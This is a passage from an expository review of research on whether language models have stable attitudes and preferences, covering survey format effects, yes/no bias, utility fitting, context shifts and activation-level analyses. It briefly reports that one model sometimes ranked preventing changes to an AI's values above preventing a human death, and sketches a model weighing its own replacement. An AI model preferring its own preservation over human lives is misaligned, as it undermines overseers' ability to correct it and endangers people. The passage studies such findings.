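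In another early comparison, Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) tested whether models share people's known habits in answering surveys. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the models mostly don't. Even models whose answers shifted in the same direction as people's after a change in wording reacted to changes, such as typing errors, that didn't significantly affect people's answers.

### Changes in format and changes in meaning

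Reversing a list of options doesn't change a question's meaning. If a model's answer changes anyway, the model could still have a stable attitude, as Achen argued about vague questions. But if a model answers in favor of spending on "assistance to the poor" and against spending on "welfare", the two phrases bring up different considerations, so the difference is evidence about what the model is evaluating and whether it has one settled view of the policy.

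In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) made both sorts of change to World Values Survey questions and ran more than 167,000 simulated interviews with nine models, all from 2024. Every model favored whichever option came last. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), which describes software for running such questionnaires, reports that Llama 3.1 8B chose an option more than 20 times as often when it was moved from first to last place. Most of the nine models also chose the middle category more often when the scale had one.

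These are the percentages of responses that stayed fully robust to four of the changes, for five of the models:

| Model | Options reversed | Random typing errors | Synonyms | Question paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 68% | 60% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 52% | 58% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 58% | 71% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32% | 48% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 32% | 32% | 16% |

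Larger models were generally more robust, though the small Mistral model did about as well as models many times its size.

A paraphrase is hard to classify because it is supposed to keep the meaning but may still bring up slightly different considerations. The typing errors are a useful comparison because they add no considerations. Llama 3.3 70B changed fewer answers after a paraphrase than after typing errors, so its changes after a paraphrase may be unrelated to meaning. Gemini 1.5 Pro changed more answers after a paraphrase, but this is only weak evidence that the wording affected its evaluation, because a paraphrase also alters much more of the text.

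The size of a change also matters, since moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" is hardly a change of mind. In *The Generation Gap* (2024), eight versions of a prompt produced inconsistent answers to 56.3 percent of 249 World Values Survey questions, but for 95.5 percent of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on the same option or one next to it. This standard is easy to meet, because on a four-point scale a middle option and its two neighbors cover three of the four possible answers.

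### Three causes of a "yes"

Current models have a related problem with yes-or-no questions. A model that says yes when asked whether it approves of an action should say no when asked whether it opposes it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Haonan Huang, 2026) cites earlier research in which models often gave the same answer to both questions, far more than human sensitivity to framing would explain.

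A model could do this because it favors the word "yes" or "no", the option in a certain position, or the affirmative verdict, which means agreeing with whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these causes with 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The questions concerned 20 moral dilemmas in which one option follows a moral rule and the other breaks it or causes harm for the greater good.

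Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model endorses the greater-good course when "yes" endorses it, and *p*₋ the same probability when "no" endorses it. Then

bias = *p*₊ − *p*₋
stance = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

A model that always answers yes has a bias of 1 and a stance of 0, and these values are reversed for a model that always endorses the greater good.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" was listed first, so it answered "no" to almost every question. When "no" was listed first, the bias was about −0.49. The average, −0.70, is the bias toward the word "no". Half the difference, −0.21, is the bias toward the last option.

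This leaves the third cause, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. Huang therefore replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which verdict and which came first. Any remaining preference for the affirmative had to come from the verdict itself. These are the results for three models without extra reasoning:

| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Due to the word | Due to position | Preference for the affirmative verdict |
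|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The two Claude models gave fewer usable answers than planned, so their figures are less certain. Luna would pass the usual check of asking both whether it approves and whether it opposes. But with neutral labels, it had the strongest preference for the affirmative verdict of any model tested, and the preference recurred with other sets of labels.

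For Sonnet and Haiku, the bias clearly comes from the format. Huang's experiment doesn't separate two possible explanations for Luna's bias. Luna may tend to agree regardless of the dilemma, in which case it could still hold a steady view. Or the question may bring up reasons for whichever position it mentions, approving or opposing, as Zaller and Feldman would expect for someone without a settled view.

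The models were much more consistent when Huang did not ask for yes-or-no answers. In one test, they rated each course of action on numerical scales in 24 forms, each in a separate conversation. Ratings from equivalent forms typically differed by about 0.14 on a stance scale from −1 to 1. In another test, the models stated a decision in their own words, and two other models classified it, agreeing with each other in 99.3 percent of cases. The decisions correlated with the numerical ratings at 0.87 for the typical model.

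This is good evidence that something in the models' answers can be stable despite format biases, because the models could not compare answers across separate conversations. But Huang never changed the text of the dilemmas, so the models could have constructed the same verdicts each time. The experiment also can't show how those verdicts would change if the meaning of the dilemmas changed.

### Why the same bias can be large or invisible

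Huang also fitted a formula that connects a model's format bias to how strongly it leans on each dilemma:

*p*₊ = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θ + *m*)/*s*)) and *p*₋ = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θ − *m*)/*s*))

Here θ is the stance from the numerical ratings, *m* is the push from the format, and *s* is how gradually the answer changes as θ changes. Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.2. When the model is evenly divided on a dilemma (θ = 0), it endorses the greater good 73 percent of the time in one format and 27 percent in the other. When θ is 0.8, the percentages are 99 and 95. The push from the format is the same in both cases, but it changes the answer much only when the model has no strong leaning.

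Format effects therefore give some information about how firm an attitude is. An answer that reverses when someone swaps two meaningless labels probably didn't reflect a firm leaning. Kang's affirmative action answers stayed steady under the same swap, which is slight evidence that the leaning was firm.

The absence of a format effect is harder to interpret. Dilemmas on which a model is already decided can hide a bias, just as saturation did in Kang's test. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to evenly divided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis and still had almost no bias toward either word, so it does seem to resist the format. Gemini 3 Flash also had little overall bias, but it was close to evenly divided on only three dilemmas. According to the formula, its result comes from a push toward "no" and a push toward the first option, which partly cancel.

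Reasoning reduced some of these effects. It brought Sonnet 4.5's bias 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest reasoning setting tested. However, Sonnet 4.6 kept its preference for a particular word even after reasoning nearly removed its preference for a position.

### Question order in simulated panels

Earlier questions can change what a later one brings to mind, so reordering questions is more like changing their meaning than reordering the answer options is. In simulated panels, question order affects the model's estimate of how someone else would answer.

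Kreutner and colleagues had ten models play 7,530 participants in a US election survey and rate their feelings toward 16 social groups from 0 to 100. The models answered the questions in separate conversations, one after another in a single conversation, or all at once. For Llama 3.3 70B, answering all at once brought the spread of ratings within each part of the population about 8 percent closer to the human spread than separate conversations did. The average error for individual people barely changed. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model Kang tested, that error was 19.3 points with questions in sequence and 20.1 with separate conversations. These figures don't measure how many answers changed, because two quite different sets of answers can be equally far from the participants' own ratings.

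Kreutner and colleagues also compared eight ways of getting an answer, using 32 million simulated responses. They advise against reading token probabilities, as Santurkar and Kang did, because the results matched people's answers poorly. This advice applies to simulating people. Probabilities can still show how one model's answer changes between two prompts, but its written answers may not change in the same way.

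The housing experiment in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* allows a more direct comparison with people. 843 Americans rated their support, from 1 to 4, for an affordable-housing project 2 miles from home and for one an eighth of a mile away. The near project came first in half of the design and the distant one in the other half. Eight open models answered the same questions in the role of Democrats, Republicans or Independents who rented, had a mortgage or owned their home outright.

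People supported the near project less than the distant one, and the drop was 0.29 points larger among owners than among renters. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to this figure, with an average of 0.24, but its result depended heavily on which project it rated first. The drop was about 0.43 points larger among its simulated owners when the distant project came first, and only about 0.06 points larger when the near project came first.

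Question order changed the human figure by only 0.04 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.17 to 0.24. People could therefore have had an order effect as large as the 0.10 points for Gemma 3 12B or the 0.16 for Mistral 7B, but Qwen's change of 0.37 lies outside the interval. The researchers did not directly test whether any model was more sensitive to order than people.

Order matters within an answer too. The researchers had three of the models explain their choice either before or after making it, and compared the results with choices made without an explanation:

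| Model | Choices that differed when the explanation came after | Choices that differed when it came before |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4% | 21% |
| Phi-4 14B | 21% | 30% |

The question and the options were the same in every condition. An explanation written before the choice becomes part of the text the model uses to choose, and Qwen mentioned distance 32 percentage points more often when it explained before choosing. For Gemma and Qwen, this is better evidence of construction than a reaction to answer letters, because the added text consisted of reasons. The result may not hold for newer models or for questions about a model's own values.

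Question order doesn't explain every error in a simulated panel. In Kim and Cho's study, Gemini's personas reported watching short videos less often than real Koreans did, even when the researchers randomized the question order. But the size of the error depended on how they framed the question. This result concerns one habit and one model, and is weak evidence about how question order affects attitudes.

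### How much people shift

In the Gallup polls that Moore collected, reversing the order of two questions typically changed the share saying yes by 5 to 12 points. These shifts aren't comparable with the 56-point drop for candidate L, which came from a single respondent. A 12-point shift in a poll could mean that about one person in eight changed their answer completely while everyone else kept theirs.

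Researchers can also measure how well respondents keep their positions relative to one another. *GYROval* (2026) tested 20 models on 225 short scenarios, each offering two courses of action. The scenarios varied in topic and in the model's role, such as advising a user or acting on the user's behalf. The answers placed each model on two scales, one from obedience to personal freedom and the other from sacred to secular values.

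Changes that didn't alter a question's meaning had little effect on the answers. Eleven models gave similar scores in English and Russian and at different temperatures, and for five models, switching on reasoning left 90 to 97 percent of the choices unchanged. Changing the topic or the role moved the average score by more than 20 percent of the scale in each case. The study used only one prompt template and one order of presentation, so it can't show that the scores would stay stable under the format changes that affected other models.

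The models' rankings in one role correlated with their rankings in another at an average of 0.65 on the first scale and 0.35 on the second. For comparison, *GYROval* cites figures for people's values of 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. People's values may have changed over those years, while the models' weights were the same in every role, so similar numbers don't mean that the models were as stable as people.

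A ranking of models can also stay the same while every model's answers change. DeepSeek v3.2's score differed by 7 percent of the scale between advising and acting, and GigaChat 2 Max's differed by 46 percent. Even the larger difference could reflect a stable view about when to defer to someone else, since a person might have good reasons to recommend one thing to a friend and do another on the friend's behalf.

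## Coherent preferences and changing contexts

Swapping two answer labels can change a model's answer to a single question, but thousands of its answers may still follow one ranking. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for such rankings in 23 models and concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models become more capable. Its results are the strongest behavioral evidence that models have stored values.

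### Fitting one scale to many choices

The researchers put together 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each question showed a model two of them, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. This format is called *forced choice*, because the model can't answer that it has no preference. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel out any preference for the letter A or B. Since 500 events make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to select a smaller set of pairs that would be as informative as possible.

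They then fitted a *Thurstonian model* to the choices. It gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much the respondent values it, and lets that number vary between questions along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The respondent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of picking *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

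where Φ(*d*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *d*.

Suppose a horse has a mean utility of 1.0, a kayak has 0.2 and $10 has −0.6, each with a variance of 0.5. The means for the horse and the kayak are 0.8 apart and their variances add up to 1, so the model should choose the horse Φ(0.8) = 79 percent of the time. It should choose the kayak over $10 equally often. The means for the horse and $10 are 1.6 apart, so the model should choose the horse over $10 Φ(1.6) = 95 percent of the time. If it did so only 60 percent of the time, no set of means and variances could fit both that result and the two 79 percent results.

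Choices can fail this test, for instance by going in a circle, where a respondent prefers the horse to the kayak, the kayak to $10, and $10 to the horse. A respondent who tossed a coin for every pair would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, while the largest models did so in less than 1 percent. The fitted scales also predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting, and did so more accurately for more capable models.

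The value that more capable models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is useful evidence because the models had no list of options to choose from.

The most widely discussed results are exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of saving *N* lives, then found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give the same utility. By this method, GPT-4o treated roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life.

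Because of the logarithm, small changes in utility can change these exchange rates considerably. If *a* is 0.5 and one Japanese life has a utility 1.15 higher than one American life, the exchange rate is *e*^(1.15/0.5), or about 10. If the gap shrinks to 0.70, the rate falls to about 4, although a shift of 0.45 would hardly be noticeable in any single choice.

### How well the ranking holds up

An orderly ranking does not have to reflect values. A program that always preferred the description with more letters would never have circular preferences, but translating the descriptions would change its ranking. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini depended on such surface features. They asked the questions in seven languages, added typing errors, reworded the instructions, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed the questions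 after long software-engineering logs. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, so they must depend mostly on what the descriptions mean.

Some choices still depended on the order of the options. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed as A. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000, and always chose the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have learned to express indifference by always answering "A". As evidence, they show that averaging the answers from both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 preference, makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices.

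But averaging would also improve predictions if GPT-4o had a format bias like those Huang measured, which decide the answer only when two options are close. Under both explanations, GPT-4o had no firm preference between the car and $3,000. The explanations differ on whether answering "A" expresses anything, and the better predictions are consistent with both.

The same method found different value systems in a single set of weights. To compare models with politicians, Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various US public figures. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. The 0.98 correlation shows that these utilities were not just noise. The fitted scale can therefore describe any character the model plays, including the default assistant.

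Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, are more skeptical of measured preferences in general. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the answer scale or asking for a number instead of words often moved the average answer by more than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift of that size is large when judging which country a model resembles, but smaller for a single answer, where it is about a third of a step on a four-point scale.

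Khan and colleagues also tested preferences indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models judged the results, either by comparing two letters or by rating each one separately. The researchers report high instability across formats in both kinds of experiment. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers showed a similar inconsistency when they chose one bet but priced the other higher.

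Their results don't necessarily conflict with the robustness checks in *Utility Engineering*, because a fitted utility averages many choices, with the options presented in both orders. A stable average doesn't show that an overall evaluation existed before the questions were asked, and the same is true of Ansolabehere and colleagues' averages for voters.

In a case study, Khan and colleagues report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model has the option of saying it is indifferent. If they are right, part of the reported value system consists of choices the model made only because it had to choose.

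### "Equal" and "depends"

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the two in 24 models and tested how much it depends on whether the models are allowed to decline a choice.

For stated preferences, they asked which of two values matters more, such as truthfulness or privacy, until they could rank 16 values. For revealed preferences, they had the models choose between two actions in 3,000 detailed dilemmas, and ranked the same values by how often the chosen action served them. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They did this under three sets of rules:

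| Abstract question about values | Dilemma | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must choose | Clearly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models could decline the abstract questions, they did so at least 48 percent of the time, and some declined every time. Mahajan and colleagues left the declined questions out of the rankings. The remaining comparisons predicted the models' decisions much better, which suggests that the models had some real priorities and that forced choice had mixed them with guesses. It also follows that the models had no general priority to report on a large share of the pairs.

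The third row is harder to interpret. Many models answered "depends" to most of the dilemmas, so the ranking was based on the few remaining decisions. A correlation near zero may therefore reflect too little data rather than a conflict between the models' decisions and their stated values. "Depends" can also be the most accurate answer. Someone who values both honesty and privacy may have firm views about every particular case but no view about which value matters more overall.

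Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's own stated ranking in its system prompt before it faced the dilemmas. If models consulted a general ranking when making decisions, reminding them of it should have made their decisions match it more closely. The reminder made a few small models slightly more consistent and many others less consistent, including all the Claude models tested. The models may have applied the list clumsily, but the result does not support the idea that an abstract ranking guides their decisions.

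### Principles, cases and longer answers

In other comparisons of stated and revealed preferences, a difference between two questions can easily look like an inconsistency. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about 23 general principles and then gave them specific cases. The share of answers that followed a principle differed between the general questions and the specific cases by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

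In one of their examples, they asked models whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations, then had them choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. A model that endorses the principle but follows the stereotype clearly fails to act on what it says.

Other examples aren't necessarily inconsistent. One general question was whether *people* care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, while in the specific case the model had to choose a partner as a character named Peter. The general question is about human behavior, so the two answers don't have to match. Another general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but in one specific case a car had to hit two people to spare five. A stable principle could permit sacrificing one person to save five but forbid sacrificing two.

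*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values models favored in short and long answers. For the short answers, models made decisions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should disclose her health status. Choosing disclosure would count in favor of honesty and courage, for example, and choosing silence in favor of privacy. For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemmas, starting with the values they preferred most. The values the models favored in their decisions were only weakly related to those they put first in their arguments. Preferences inferred from 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than with those inferred from five.

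These correlations understate the agreement, because both measures are noisy. If each measure correlated at 0.5 with a repeat of itself, two measures of the same preferences would also correlate at about 0.5. For example, when Nair and Wang drew several long answers to the same dilemma from OLMo 7B, the answers agreed poorly with each other. A decision also credits every value on the winning side, while an ordered list separates them. All the models had fewer than 10 billion weights, so the results may not apply to current large models.

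*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) provides more favorable evidence for stored values, because it tested whether models act on their preferences without being asked to. It reports that five models had highly consistent preferences between entities across two methods of measurement. When simulated users asked for advice on donations, all five gave advice that matched these preferences, and they refused more often for recipients they liked less. The preferences had less influence on the quality of the models' work. On a question-answering test, two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity was involved, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear difference.

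Ghafouri and colleagues list predicting behavior as one sign of a genuine preference, and the donation results meet that criterion. But recommending a charity is close to saying which charity one prefers, so a model could produce both answers on the spot by the same procedure.

### Changing the task

The software logs that Mazeika and colleagues placed before their questions were unrelated to the choices. In actual use, a model often makes choices as part of a task, and the task can affect which considerations seem relevant. Trhlik and colleagues therefore presented each choice in five ways: on its own, and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They named the task in one line before the options and told the model to reason within it in another line after them. The model could then write up to 768 tokens before answering A or B. The main patterns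 also appeared when it had to answer immediately. Across five models, the two experiments produced more than 1.2 million choices.

In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has cooler people, and two had more objective answers: which country is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of the five contexts. The difference was significant in 37 percent of the 300 tests.

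The 37 percent is the share of tests that found a significant difference, not the share of choices that changed. Each test combined the results for all 105 pairs of countries, with 20 repetitions of each choice in both orders, so even modest shifts could be significant. The comparison with the controls is more informative. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests, compared with 3 of 30 for paraphrases and 8 of 150 for changes in temperature. About 5 percent of tests would be significant by chance.

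The changes also went in the same direction in all five models, which ranked countries in the Global South higher when writing a video script and countries in the Global North higher when they had no task. The plain question that most researchers use is therefore a context with its own effect. Trhlik and colleagues found that the rankings it produced often differed more from those in the other contexts than those did from one another.

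Significant differences appeared in 40 percent of the tests on matters of taste and in 31 percent of those on more objective questions, such as life expectancy. Life expectancy has a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is writing a school essay, and the models presumably have some stored information about it. If a change of task can still alter their choices on such questions, it can alter how they report stored information, so a similar change on a question of taste does not prove that nothing was stored.

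The second experiment repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes concerning human lives, animals, money, world events, the powers of AI systems and the model's own future. On average, the rankings from two contexts correlated at 0.96, and an outcome moved by 2.5 places out of 50. Much of this agreement comes from easy comparisons, such as one between a nuclear war and receiving a dollar. Rankings within a single category could change much more. Qwen's rankings of human lives in different regions correlated at only 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most.

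| Model | Country tests with a significant shift | Outcomes that significantly changed rank between at least two contexts | Median change in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 60 | 44% | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 of 60 | 60% | 2.15× |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 of 60 | 70% | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 of 60 | 60% | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 60 | 70% | 3.68× |

The last column shows the ratio of a model's largest to smallest exchange rate for the same pair of outcomes across the five contexts. The average of the five medians is 2.47. The largest of five noisy measurements will always exceed the smallest, so part of this difference would appear even if context had no effect. Exchange rates typically differed by a factor of 1.55 between two contexts.

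These exchange rates also differ from the ones in *Utility Engineering*. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" at zero and divided one outcome's utility by the other's, so a factor of 2.47 doesn't mean that a model would give up 2.47 times as many lives. The ratio also becomes unstable when the second utility is close to zero, which probably explains why a few pairs changed by a factor of more than 100 in one model. Changes in rank are better evidence because they don't depend on this calculation. In school essays, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other three contexts.

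The most capable of the five models was the most sensitive to context and the smallest was the least, though five models are too few to establish a trend. Mazeika and colleagues had found that more capable models have more coherent preferences. Both findings can be true, because a capable model may apply a consistent standard within each task and also adjust more to what the task requires.

None of this shows that the models' own preferences changed. As in a simulated survey, a model writing a Reddit post may choose what a typical Reddit user would say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in the model's guess about what the user wants.

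### Changing who asks

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include tests of the models' preferences about tasks and their own circumstances. According to Trhlik and colleagues, the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview showed that choices between pairs of options shifted substantially depending on who asked and how they asked. The test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about the model's welfare.

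Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, in a change from earlier models, Sonnet 5 showed no aversion to tasks that a user presented coldly or contemptuously. This implies that its predecessors did. Such an aversion doesn't necessarily mean that a model's preferences are unstable, since many people steadily prefer not to work for someone who insults them. A researcher would have to determine whether the model dislikes the task itself less when the user is polite, or dislikes only the rude user.

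Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1's ratings of its own circumstances were mildly positive and highly consistent across repeated interviews. But the model most often raised the concern that its reports might be positive only because it had been trained to give them. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly criticized an earlier model for answering such questions "as if it has been trained on how to respond".

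If this criticism is right, training has stored the answer in the model's weights, but may not have stored the evaluation that the answer seems to report. A person who has memorized "I'm very happy here" will say so to every interviewer, so consistency across interviewers can't reveal that the answer was memorized. Choices between tasks might reveal this in a model, because they don't repeat the question it learned to answer.

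According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had models choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 invented tasks. The best predictors of their choices were how helpful, how harmless and how difficult each task was. This pattern is equally consistent with a stored liking for helpful work and with a preference that the model builds for each new task from the same few features. Since the tasks were invented for the test, the models could hardly have had a stored evaluation of each one.

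*Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a smaller study on the forum LessWrong, tested how GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated tasks. The rating for two tasks in a row rose with the sum of their separate ratings, as it should if each task has a value of its own. But the ratings changed when the models answered in free text instead of a fixed format.

New information can also be a good reason to change an answer. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic asked Claude Opus 5 how likely it was that its interests matter morally. The model's estimate was 41 percent, but it fell to between 15 and 35 percent when the model had access to a draft of the system card and extensive internal documents. A person with settled standards of evidence might revise an estimate in the same way, although Mowshowitz suspects that the choice of documents pushed the model toward a lower figure.

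### From an orderly ranking to a stored value

Mazeika and colleagues infer that the models have values of their own because their choices are orderly. Unlike the students Ariely and colleagues studied, the models had no earlier choices to stay consistent with, so something else must have led them to similar evaluations each time.

A procedure could produce coherent preferences. Suppose a model scores every outcome on public benefit and on importance to itself, then adds the scores using weights that depend on the task. Saving a stranger scores 3 for benefit and 0 for personal importance, and avoiding its own replacement scores 1 and 2. If the weights for a news article are 1 for benefit and 0.5 for personal importance, saving the stranger wins 3 to 2. If the weights are reversed for a personal video script, it loses 1.5 to 2.5. Within each task, the model's choices would never be circular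 and a Thurstonian scale would fit them very well, even though no total for either outcome would exist until someone asked.

Retraining doesn't show which kind of process produces the choices either. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to agree with a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement on new questions rose from 73 to 91 percent. They drew the new questions from the same 373 outcomes as the training questions, so the model could have learned a value for each outcome or a better way to work out those values.

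Choices that change with the task don't rule out a stored value, because the value may include conditions. Someone can firmly believe that a news report should treat all countries alike and that a personal video should express the speaker's tastes. Their choices will differ between the two tasks even though their belief stays the same.

New experiments could separate these possibilities better than the existing ones do. In each task, an experimenter could ask the model both which option the article should favor and which option the model itself prefers. If only the first answer changed between tasks, the model would be adapting to its reader while its own preference stayed the same. This would be evidence for a stored value, especially if the model also acted on that preference in tasks where the context gave reasons against it.

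If the model's own preference changed too, researchers could test whether the changes followed a rule. They could use news articles, school essays and Reddit posts to work out how the model's choices depend on the audience and the writer's role, then predict its choices in legal advice or a private letter. Accurate predictions would be evidence of a stable but conditional value, whether the model stores it or rebuilds it each time.

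The clearest evidence that models construct preferences during questioning would come from the reasoning they write before choosing. A researcher could take the reasoning that a model produced for a Reddit post, remove every mention of Reddit, and insert it before the plain question. This would give the model no new information, since it wrote the reasoning itself. If the insertion reversed the model's choice, and inserting its reasoning from a school essay reversed it back, the choice would depend on which considerations happened to be in the text, as Zaller and Feldman proposed for people. Researchers would need to test close choices, such as those between human lives, animals and the model's own future, because almost any reasoning would leave nuclear war at the bottom of the list.

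## What is found inside the model

Changing the text before a question can show that the text affects the answer. To find out how, researchers examine the numbers the model computes along the way. At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its *activations*. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, where many properties of the text, such as a positive or negative tone, correspond to directions. A *probe* is a simple formula, trained on labeled examples, that estimates such a property from the activations. A probe doesn't show whether the model uses that information, so researchers also edit the activations and see whether the answer changes. In *patching*, they copy activations from one run of the model into another. In *ablation*, they erase the information along a direction, for example by replacing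 it with an average value. In *steering*, they shift the activations along a direction.

### How one answer shifts the next

Armstrong used these methods to explain one source of order effects, the shift that an inserted "Yes" or "No" causes in a model's next answer. The experiment covered 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, with six yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether most politicians are honest and whether they are overpaid. Asking every two questions about the same thing in both orders gave 3,600 question pairs. The 22 open-weight models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights, and in the main version they answered as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. Armstrong measured the shift as a difference in log-odds:

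effect = log-odds of "yes" after an inserted "Yes" − log-odds of "yes" after an inserted "No"

Many of the second answers were saturated, as in Kang's test. When the 19 instruction-tuned models answered the second question on its own, they gave one answer a probability of at least 99 percent in about two-thirds of the pairs. Log-odds stay informative in such cases because of how a model produces probabilities. Its final step gives each possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities, and the log-odds are roughly the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no". A push of a given size changes that difference equally wherever it starts, but it changes the probability less and less near 0 and 100 percent:

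| "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.9% | 40.9 points | 2.3 |
| 90% | 98.9% | 8.9 points | 2.3 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 2.3 |

The drawback is that a clear shift in log-odds may hardly ever change the model's answer. In 21 of the 22 models, the inserted word changed the probability of "yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the other, the smallest Qwen3 model, the average change was 71 points.

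Armstrong looked for the internal cause by comparing activations at the inserted word, where the two conversations first differed. For each question, subtracting the activations for "No" from those for "Yes" gives a direction. The more similar two questions' directions were, the more an inserted "Yes" to one pushed the model toward "yes" on the other, with rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.85 across models.

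The directions for different questions also had a lot in common. Armstrong averaged them into one shared direction *u* for each model, then ablated it in the layers where later tokens pick up information about the first answer:

new activations = *h* − ((*h* · *u*) − *m*)*u*

Here *h* · *u* measures how far the activations *h* extend along *u*, and *m* is its average over ordinary text. After the edit, *h* · *u* always equals *m*, whichever word Armstrong had inserted. In the instruction-tuned models, the edit left an average of 6 percent of the effect, and at most 17 percent for any model at any level of confidence. Ablating a random direction left 75 to 106 percent. The ablation worked equally well on saturated and unsaturated answers.

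### The same direction with opposite results

The direction does not always push the second answer the same way. Armstrong moved the activations at an inserted "No" a fixed distance along it, toward those for "Yes", and recorded what happened to the second answer. For some questions, the answer moved toward "no" instead, and this was more common after instruction tuning:

| Model | Questions that moved toward "no", before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
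|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 43% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen3 4B, later release (Instruct-2507) | 0% | 96% |

Moving the opposite way is sometimes reasonable, since someone who has just called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. But that can't explain a figure of 96 percent, because many of the questions would normally get the same answer, such as whether most nurses are honest and whether they are trustworthy. The comparison covers only three base models, too few to show how general the change is.

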